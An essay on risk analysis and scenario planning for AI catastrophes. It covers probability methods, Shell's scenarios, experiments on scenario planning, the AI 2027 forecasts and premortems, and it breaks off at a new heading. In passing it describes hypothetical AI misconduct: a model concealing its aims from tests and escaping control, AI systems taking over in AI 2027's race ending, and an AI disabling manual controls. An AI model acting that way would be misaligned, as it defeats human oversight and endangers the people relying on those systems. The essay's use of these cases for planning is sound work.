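# Scenario analysis and risk management for AI worst cases: the methods and their record in other high-hazard fields

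## What risk analysis of rare catastrophes involves

Risk analysis is the organised study of harm before it happens. Engineers, regulators and insurers developed most of its methods for nuclear reactors, aircraft, banks and civil emergencies, where a single accident can do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Governments and AI companies now use those methods to prepare for catastrophes that AI might cause.

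Planning for AI worst cases focuses mainly on large-scale misuse (such as an attacker using a model to help build a biological weapon), loss of control over AI systems, and the failure of critical infrastructure. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out the aftermath of a catastrophic event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack, started by rogue AI agents or a human attacker, that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI told Curi that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that even without an attack, a fault in a utility's AI-enabled control system could leave customers without electricity or water. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's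 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) breaks a risk analysis into three parts: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how much harm would it do? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this definition of risk.

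Each answer to the first question is a scenario, a described sequence of events that leads from a source of harm to the harm itself. The analyst then attaches a probability and a measure of damage to it. One line of the analysis is therefore a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of lines:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, … N

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and the risk it poses depends on the safeguards against it. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much less risky in a liner than in a rowboat because the liner is a safeguard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI. A model's score on a test of dangerous capability measures a hazard. To assess the risk, analysts also have to work out who would use the capability, against what,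 and by which steps harm would follow.

Much of the public argument about AI catastrophe concerns those steps. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as science fiction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what he sees as irresponsible development, believes the danger is real but admits that specific scenarios are very hard to convey. This is a serious problem for risk analysis because an analyst cannot estimate the probability of a scenario that nobody has described.

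Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 report that first applied these ideas to a whole nuclear plant, raised a related objection. They argued that any list of scenarios is finite while the ways to fail are endless, so the real danger lies in whatever the analysts missed. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is incomplete, but noted that this counts equally against the list for any alternative to a reactor. They proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest. Nothing in this category has happened yet, because any scenario that had happened would be listed separately. That absence always provides some evidence about the category's probability, but the evidence is weak for a technology with a short history.

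### Why probability times harm is not enough

People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence". Suppose one activity kills ten people every year, and another has one chance in 100,000 each year of killing a million. Both average ten deaths a year. Hospitals and insurers can plan for ten deaths every year. The second activity will almost always kill nobody but might one year kill a million, so its yearly toll is never ten. That toll has a standard deviation of about 3,160 deaths, more than 300 times the average.

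Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted analysts to show a curve. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. In the example, the curve for the steady activity stays at 1 up to ten deaths and then drops to zero. The curve for the other activity stays at 0.00001 up to a million deaths.

Even specialists still use the product. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the NRC's research office, that a regulator can easily compare a single number with a numerical safety goal. That is a fair reason to calculate the product, provided analysts also consider the curve.

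### The working cycle

Organisations ask the three questions in a repeating cycle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. A water company that wants an AI system to run its pumps might go through the cycle as follows.

1. Planning. The company decides which equipment and which harms the exercise covers, and writes down what it will not tolerate, such as a hospital without water.
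2. Identifying. Engineers list what could go wrong: the system acts on a faulty sensor reading, or an intruder feeds it false instructions.
3. Analysing. They estimate how likely each scenario is and how bad it would be.
4. Judging. Managers compare the results with the limits from the planning stage.
5. Treating. Where a risk is over the limit, the company adds a safeguard (a manual override, a reserve tank) and analyses the risk again with the safeguard in place.

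Monitoring continues throughout this process. Staff watch for near misses and changed conditions, and they return to the list when there is a new version of the software. The EU code also requires developers to repeat the process until every risk they have identified is acceptable. As part of monitoring, developers have two days to report a model that has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

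Deciding how much risk to tolerate takes more than calculation. Kaplan and Garrick thought the usual question, "what is an acceptable risk?", was badly put because people accept risk only in return for something. They thought a decision-maker should compare the costs, benefits and risks of each option and accept the risk that comes with the best one. Under this approach, a large risk can be acceptable, and a small one can be unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely. A fixed limit is cruder, but the company has to state it before seeing the results, which makes it harder to adjust to suit them.

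The definition of risk also depends on the standard. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes positive effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues follow Guide 51 on content, and they exclude treatments that do not themselves reduce harm, such as insurance, which protects only the company's finances.

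### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

Risk analysis is broadly either deterministic or probabilistic. In a deterministic analysis, engineers choose a set of severe events in advance and check that the system survives each one. The water company might require that supply continue after the loss of any single pump. The system passes or fails regardless of how often pumps break. In a probabilistic analysis, engineers consider a much wider range of events, including combinations of small failures, and estimate how often each would occur and what its effects would be.

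A deterministic rule is easy to state and inspect, and it needs no probabilities, which is an advantage where nobody has good ones. But its value depends on which events are chosen. An accident outside the chosen set gets no attention, and engineers cannot tell which events inside it deserve the most money. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a probabilistic framework for reactors in 1967. One attraction was that it removed the need to sort accidents into "credible" and "incredible", but it requires many estimates, some of them poor.

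Regulators usually combine the two approaches. Touzet and colleagues found both in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, with deterministic guarantees reserved for the events that society will not accept. They want the same mix for AI but see an obstacle to such guarantees. Engineers can guarantee how a valve behaves because they designed it from known principles, but developers train an AI model by fitting billions of numbers to data, so they have no comparable blueprint from which to derive a guarantee.

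### Randomness and lack of knowledge

A probability can express two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an engineer is about to start a pump 1,000 times. The number of failures will vary by chance from one run of 1,000 to the next, even if the engineer knows the pump's failure rate exactly. Analysts call this aleatory uncertainty. The engineer may also not know the failure rate. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more testing or better theory can reduce. Siu and colleagues add that the border between the two is partly a modelling choice, so an analyst should say which quantities the model treats as random.

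Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, distinguishes "frequency", which is how often something happens over repeated trials, from "probability", which is the degree of confidence that the evidence supports. An honest answer to "how likely is it?" therefore includes a range of possible frequencies and a probability for each.

The distinction affects what to do next. A spare pump is a good safeguard against random failure, but if nobody understands why the pumps fail, the spare may fail for the same reason, and the money might be better spent finding the cause. Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic. There is little history, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and good behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

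### Learning from events that have not happened

Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, but someone who estimates the probability of a reactor meltdown or an engineered pandemic may work for a whole career without a single result to check. Even if there were one, it would be weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. Siu and colleagues illustrate this with two dice. Seven is the most likely total, at about 17 per cent, but throwing a twelve does not show that the odds were wrong.

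A long run without an accident does carry some information, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose an event has the same probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability that it never occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that expression equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

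p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who claimed complication rates of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try the new one on 167 patients and see no reactions. The bound on its reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, twelve times the standard agent's rate of 0.15 per cent. So the new agent could be safer than the standard one or a good deal worse. Lowering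 the bound to the standard agent's rate would take 2,000 patients without a reaction, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million.

Catastrophes are too rare to provide that many trials. If each year counts as one trial, fifty years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above about 6 per cent. The trials must also be alike. Siu and colleagues object to simple accident counts for nuclear plants on this ground, since plants differ from one another and change over the years. The problem is worse for AI, because a clean record from last year covers a different model from this year's.

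The 1.8 per cent bound is a ceiling, not a best estimate, and Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what doctors already know. Suppose that before the trial the doctors expect the new drug to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95 per cent sure that its rate is below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives an average estimate of 0.022 per cent and a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.11 per cent, about a sixteenth of the original bound from the same patients. Much of that reduction comes from the starting assumption, which the doctors could at least base on an older drug. Even the starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral give upper limits here ranging from almost zero to 1.8 per cent.

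Taking the highest figure is not always cautious, either, because it can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. The chance that she was ill came out below 2 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 3/13,000, but 5.3 per cent with the paper's estimate of one in 14,000.

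### Four tests of performance

If accidents alone cannot show whether a method works, it needs a broader examination. There are four tests: coverage, calibration, decisions and outcomes.

A method can be judged on coverage, meaning whether it listed what later happened. After the Fukushima reactor accidents in 2011, critics complained that probabilistic assessments had not predicted that sequence. Siu and colleagues reply that no list is complete, and that listing thousands of sequences at least leaves fewer out. But a long enough list will contain almost anything, so it also matters whether the entry was specific enough for somebody to act on.

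An analyst's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events given a 10 per cent chance occur. Nobody can run that check on once-in-a-million-years events, but analysts can check the failure rates of individual components. Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, and the NRC found their recorded failure rates broadly consistent with the figures in its risk assessments. This supports the figures for those components but does not show whether the analysts combined them correctly.

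One test of a risk analysis is whether it led anyone to act differently, and evidence for this is easier to find than for other tests. In 1988, after probabilistic studies had pointed to the danger of a total loss of alternating-current power, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require that nuclear plants be able to keep their reactors cooled through such a blackout for a specified time. An analysis that managers commission after they have made a decision fails this test, even if its estimates are good.

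Judging a method by its outcomes means asking whether fewer people came to harm and whether the method was the reason. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They may well be right, but nuclear operators also made major improvements in response to actual accidents, and the two influences are hard to separate. The best evidence would compare plants, airlines or banks that used a method with similar ones that did not, and count the smaller failures that come before a disaster. Counting disasters is seldom enough, because if the yearly probability was low to begin with, a few decades without one would be expected with or without the method.

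## Scenario planning and its effect on judgement

Scenario planning is one method for thinking about worst cases without using probabilities. An organisation writes several descriptions of the future and tests its plans against each. Each one describes a whole world, including its politics, prices and technology, rather than a single route to an accident. The method suits decisions that will last for decades, such as building a port, where a single forecast is likely to be wrong.

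### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn developed scenario planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In 1967 he led an exercise at the Hudson Institute in which planners from large companies imagined the world up to 2000. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took part. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from Shell's scenario archive, describes how they used the method. Shell had been relying on computerised five-year forecasts that predicted steady growth. Its first scenario exercise instead described two possible futures. In one, trade and growth continued much as before. In the other, producing countries restricted the supply of oil, Western governments intervened in the market, and the big oil companies declined. In 1971 the planners began another set of scenarios, called the Rapids.

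An oil embargo followed in the winter of 1973–74, and the price of oil jumped. Wack later wrote that the Rapids had allowed Shell to foresee the rise. The management magazine strategy+business credits scenario planning with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the price shock of 1979, the oil market's collapse in 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union.

The part of this story about foresight is largely true. Shell's planners described a shortage with political causes years before one occurred. But BP had also foreseen that OPEC, the producers' organisation, might constrain supply, and by 1972 President Nixon was acknowledging a coming fuel shortage, so a company could have had the same warning without writing scenarios.

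There is also some evidence that the scenarios influenced a decision. According to Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning*, Shell's refinery coordinator, Jan Choufoer, used them to argue for equipment that turns heavy fuels into light ones, because customers could replace heavy fuels more easily if oil became expensive. This is the right kind of evidence, but one refinery policy, retold decades later on a teaching website, is not enough to support the whole claim.

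The popular account is weakest on results. Oil companies in general made very large profits from the price rise, so Shell's profits are not evidence that it planned better. A fair test would compare Shell with rivals that had similar oilfields and refineries but did not use scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* describes the popular account as "mythologization" and notes that historians on Shell's payroll wrote the company's official history. It also reports that Shell passed its early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, so the scenarios were partly meant to persuade.

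Defenders of scenario planning can reply that it was never meant to predict events, a view taken by a 2013 article in Harvard Business Review. Their best support is Vecchiato's study of Shell in Russia between 1994 and 2016. Shell's scenarios missed some major events there, but they described the growing importance of gas and pipelines and a more interventionist government. Vecchiato argues that managers who had thought about those things were quicker to notice and respond to changes that nobody had foreseen. Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia. Quicker responses are a more believable benefit than accurate predictions, but the benefit is also harder to disprove, because if scenarios get credit whether or not they come true, it is difficult to say what would count as a failure.

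### The scenario-axes method

A standard way to build a set of scenarios is to choose two major uncertainties and write a scenario for each combination of their possible outcomes. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) describes a version that takes two or three workshops.

The organisers first agree a framing question with the people in charge (here, which programme to fund) and interview them about what they are unsure of. At the first workshop, participants list every uncertainty that could affect the answer, such as how fast models improve, who can obtain them and how the public reacts. They rank the items by impact and by uncertainty, and two that score high on both become the axes.

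The officials might choose access (whether a few companies keep control of the strongest models or anyone can download them) and warning (whether dangerous faults show up first in small incidents or appear without notice) from the list. Combining the possible outcomes gives four scenarios. Participants give each a name and a theme, and the organisers write each one up as a story, using the other items on the list for detail. At the second workshop, participants read the drafts and object to anything implausible.

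At the last workshop, participants consider the decision in each scenario. Bodin and colleagues had them plot the risk and return of every option in all four scenarios. The invented scores below illustrate the idea using a single measure, usefulness. A negative score means the programme would be a waste in that scenario.

| Programme | Few companies, early warning | Few companies, no warning | Open access, early warning | Open access, no warning | Worst score |
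|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside AI companies | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| A centre for reporting incidents | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Manual backups for water, power and hospitals | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Inspectors are useful while there are only a few companies to inspect, and a reporting centre is useful if there are small incidents to report. Manual backups are the least useful programme in the first scenario, but they are worth having in every scenario. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) defines a robust investment as one that is useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none, so only the backups are robust.

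A forecaster who assigned probabilities to the worlds might choose differently. If the first world has a 70 per cent chance and the others 10 per cent each, the inspectors score 2.0 on average, the reporting centre 1.5 and the backups 1.3. The robust programme protects the officials against the less likely worlds, but in the likeliest one it scores 1 when they could have had 3. Accepting that loss is reasonable only if nobody can justify the 70 per cent estimate.

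The backups are also robust only across these four worlds. If the real danger turned out to be an AI system that had already disabled the manual controls, the table would have been no help. Planners can start from a longer list of parameters, as the Centre for Future Generations did when it used 25 for the AI scenarios it published in 2025. But even if each parameter had only two settings, 25 parameters would produce more than 33 million combinations, and the planners would have to use their judgement to discard nearly all of them.

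### What the experiments found

Supporters of scenario planning often say that it reduces overconfidence. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on how the method affects managers' judgement, all with student participants. Two of the experiments measured confidence, and they found opposite effects.

Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares. After using scenarios, they widened the ranges around their forecasts, meaning they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago five decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because of their designs, or because the MBA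 students were more familiar with their subject. Only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, so the rise in confidence is better supported than the fall, at least for novices forecasting the distant future.

The third experiment was about framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Many people, for example, prefer an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive to one that kills 10 per cent. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

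Phadnis and colleagues then tested the method on people who make such decisions professionally. They ran day-long workshops for three US transport agencies, which invited executives, planners and other specialists to judge investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The experts answered the same questions again after working through one scenario in a group, and a third time after hearing about all the scenarios.

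At a state transport department, the researchers compared 343 pairs of judgements from before and after the whole exercise. In 189 pairs (55 per cent), the expert had changed the recommendation, the stated confidence or both. Overall confidence hardly changed, because the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. A second workshop, at an ocean port, showed the same pattern: 69 per cent of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

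The study had no control group because the agencies wanted every expert's advice, so the 55 per cent figure does not isolate the effect of the scenario exercise. People who answer the same question twice, some days apart, often give slightly different answers, and the study counted any shift on a four-point confidence scale as a change. Some of the 189 changes would probably have happened without the exercise.

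The direction of the changes is more informative. After the port experts worked with a single scenario, 63 per cent of their changed judgements about investments useful in that scenario became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For investments that were wasteful in it, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so people come to favour investments that are useful in whichever scenario they receive. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the same groups had decided which investments counted as useful. It was also weak among the people who were surest at the start, who changed only about 36 per cent of their judgements in both workshops. Less certain experts at the state department changed about 70 per cent.

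In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of spending money on each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside funds and choose the projects later. After the experts had seen several scenarios, support for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. In their statistical test, the researchers treated the 351 answers as independent although they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it appears. The shift still makes sense, because someone who has spent a day considering several different futures has more reason to keep a choice open.

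In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues made the comparison that the workshops lacked. They asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Some participants used a computer tool built around scenarios, and others used a version built around forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but scenario users picked robust strategies significantly more often. The researchers attributed this largely to the attention scenario users paid to the worst futures.

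The table of AI programmes shows how that can happen. A forecast of 10 per cent cuts the values in the bad column to a tenth before anyone considers them. In a set of scenarios, that column gets the same weight as the others, and the −2 is hard to miss. This is useful if people would otherwise ignore unlikely disasters, but it can also lead them to spend too much on protection against a future that really is improbable. Scenarios without probabilities give them no way to tell whether it is.

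It is less clear whether scenario planning makes people more careful. Bodin and colleagues surveyed 170 people from ten organisations before and after scenario projects, and found that their decision-making became more intuitive. The researchers had predicted this and regard it as a benefit in fast-changing conditions. It might be a drawback in decisions about a rare catastrophe, where nobody has the experience that makes intuition reliable.

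These experiments are evidence that scenarios change judgements, but none of them followed the decisions long enough to find out whether they were good. One field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

The main psychological danger of scenarios is the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people thought it likelier that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

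P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The extra detail made Linda's life more coherent, and people took coherence for probability. Scenario writers often mislead their readers in the same way, usually without meaning to. In one possible scenario, a company automates its AI research, the resulting model conceals its aims, the company's tests miss this, managers release the model because of a rival's progress, and the model then gets out of control. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the ones before it have happened, every step looks likely, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A sixth step at 80 per cent would lower that to about 26 per cent, even if it explained the other steps and made the story more convincing.

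The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because one story about it is improbable. If a model could get out of control in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 3 per cent chance, the total chance of losing control would be 30 per cent, which is the figure planners need. A good story can cause both mistakes at once, because it can make one route seem too likely while distracting people from the other nine.

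### AI 2027 and its forecasts

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which describes the near future almost month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its research, and each generation helps build the next. A Chinese rival tries to steal the technology, and during 2027 the systems overtake humans at every task. The story has a "race" ending, in which the AI systems take over and humanity does not survive, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

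This exercise differs from Shell's. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal is "predictive accuracy", and they wanted claims definite enough for others to check later. They wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. They wrote the second ending to show how things might go well from roughly the same start.

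Lifland and his co-authors did not expect every detail of *AI 2027* to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they tried to choose the most likely outcome for the big questions and then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. They gave the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. The year in the title was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

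Several newspapers missed this distinction when they reported, around the start of 2026, that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had pushed back its date for catastrophe. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. Some had compared the old forecast's most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look larger than it was.

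The authors' forecasts have since moved several times:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent.
- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.
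- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly.
- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The November change was by far the largest. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50 per cent chance of such a researcher before 2029. The main cause of the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large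 a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model.

Forecasters should revise when the evidence changes, and this group publishes both its revisions and its reasons. The scenario was also definite enough to be graded in February. But the November surprise is a reason to doubt the model. One unlikely result does not prove the model wrong, though its builders believe it was and are looking for the fault. Anyone who had based a schedule on the model's August figures would have had to redo it within three months.

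### Critics and evidence of influence

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls AI 2027 a work of fiction that looks like science. Marcus supposes that the story depends on eight independent developments, gives each a 5 per cent chance, and multiplies them to get about one in 26 billion. He is applying the rule that people break when they commit the conjunction fallacy, but the answer depends almost entirely on the inputs. At 80 per cent each, eight steps give 17 per cent. The steps are not independent either, since an AI that is very good at AI research would make several of the later ones more likely. And governments don't need to know the probability of the complete story, which includes details such as the bioengineered pets that replace humanity in the race ending.

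Marcus also expected much slower progress, and thought the scenario probably underestimated the time left to prepare by years, if not decades. Later evidence has weakened this objection. Lifland and Kokotajlo's first grading found progress behind schedule, but the METR estimate suggests the opposite. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were further off, while AI company leaders expected slightly too much progress.

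The complaint that AI 2027 offers no serious alternative is harder to answer. Its two endings branch from the same events, including fast AI progress and a race between the United States and China. An official who prepared for both would still have no plan for a world in which progress stalls, or in which dozens of groups have equally powerful models. The port experts in Phadnis and colleagues' research came to favour the investments that suited the one scenario they had studied, and readers of AI 2027 may do the same. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as "the least bad plan we currently know of". The successor is openly a recommendation, and readers should judge it by whether its measures would also work in other futures.

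The evidence that AI 2027 has changed any decision is thin. According to Marcus, US Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September 2026. This shows that people in power have noticed the scenario, but not that it has led to a budget, a law or a cancelled project. Marcus fears that it has backfired by helping AI companies raise money and giving hawks in both countries a reason to speed up. That is plausible, but Marcus has no measurements to support it. Researchers could test both claims at modest cost by asking officials which measures they would fund, giving some of them AI 2027 and others a varied set of scenarios or none, and then asking again.

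## Red teams, premortems and crisis exercises

Scenario planners compare several futures before they choose a plan. Red teams, devil's advocates, premortems and tabletop exercises usually come later, once there is a plan, to find out how it could fail. Each of these four practices needs different inputs and gives different results, though managers often use the names loosely. The table applies all four to a water company's plan to run its pumps by hand if an AI control system fails.

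| Practice | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | The plan, and a group free to act as an opponent | Try to defeat the plan | Demonstrated weaknesses, such as a backup site that nobody guards |
| Devil's advocate | A proposal, and one member told to oppose it | Argue about it in a meeting | Objections, and perhaps a different decision |
| Premortem | The plan, and the people who will carry it out | Assume it has failed and explain why | A list of possible causes, such as too few staff who know the valves |
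| Tabletop exercise | An invented crisis, and the officials who would manage it | Talk through their decisions as news arrives | Gaps between organisations, such as two agencies that each expect the other to send water tankers |

A red team can produce the strongest evidence because its members try to beat the plan and other people can watch what happens. A premortem produces only a list of suspected causes, but it is quick and needs no special staff. Tabletop exercises vary most in scale. At an OECD workshop, experts compared the short "Rapid Reflection Exercises" of the Swiss Federal Chancellery, a large exercise that Germany holds every two years, and one for heads of government at a nuclear security summit in The Hague.

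### What premortems change

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who then uses the full list to strengthen the plan. In a military software project Klein describes, a member who had been silent until the premortem warned that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

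Klein cited one experiment in support. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event if they imagined that it had certainly happened than if they imagined that it might. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein reported this as a 30 per cent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, and a longer list may still omit the one that matters.

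Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and measured their confidence in it. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among students assessing a university's response to a security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and nobody carried out either plan to test whether they were. In the lockdown study, the premortem group's confidence also rose the most after the students thought of solutions.

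A better check is whether people's confidence matches the outcomes. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports a study of lawyers who estimated their chances of reaching a stated goal in a case. The researchers asked some of them to list reasons why they might fail, then compared the estimates with the results once the cases ended. The lawyers were generally overconfident, and listing reasons did not make their estimates more accurate. The exercise differed from a full premortem because the lawyers did not have to assume that they had lost, but the result is a warning against relying on a list of worries to correct overconfidence.

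In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) tested the full premortem on 2,345 people who were predicting basketball and American football results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence but led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who did a premortem were no more likely than the comparison groups to try to improve their results. An AI company could make the same mistake if its premortem covered hackers and hostile governments but not its own release schedule.

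The best evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams, gave them a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and allowed 45 minutes to find its risks. A panel scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Compared with teams that brainstormed, the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project behind the exercise, which is much closer to what a safety team needs than producing more reasons.

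A team still has to act on the list its premortem produces. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of their main worries was that their games were too complicated, yet surprisingly few teams simplified the design. In a series of timed field exercises with 52 army cadets, teams committed fewer fouls when they planned with a premortem than when they used the standard military procedure, and took no longer. Fouls are a direct measure of performance, but a field exercise lasts hours and gives quick feedback, while a plan for an AI catastrophe might wait years for its first use.

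Organisations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and strongly recommended the method for finding risks. But the site's staff had already credited it with great improvements before the review began, and the reviewers looked at the risks it found rather than whether it prevented accidents.

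Premortems are also awkward for governments. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run them in government, warn that news of one may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy. Participants can also use the exercise to water down a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, with no written record. This probably makes people more candid, but it also means nobody can check later whether the problems they raised were fixed.

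### Assigned and sincere disagreement

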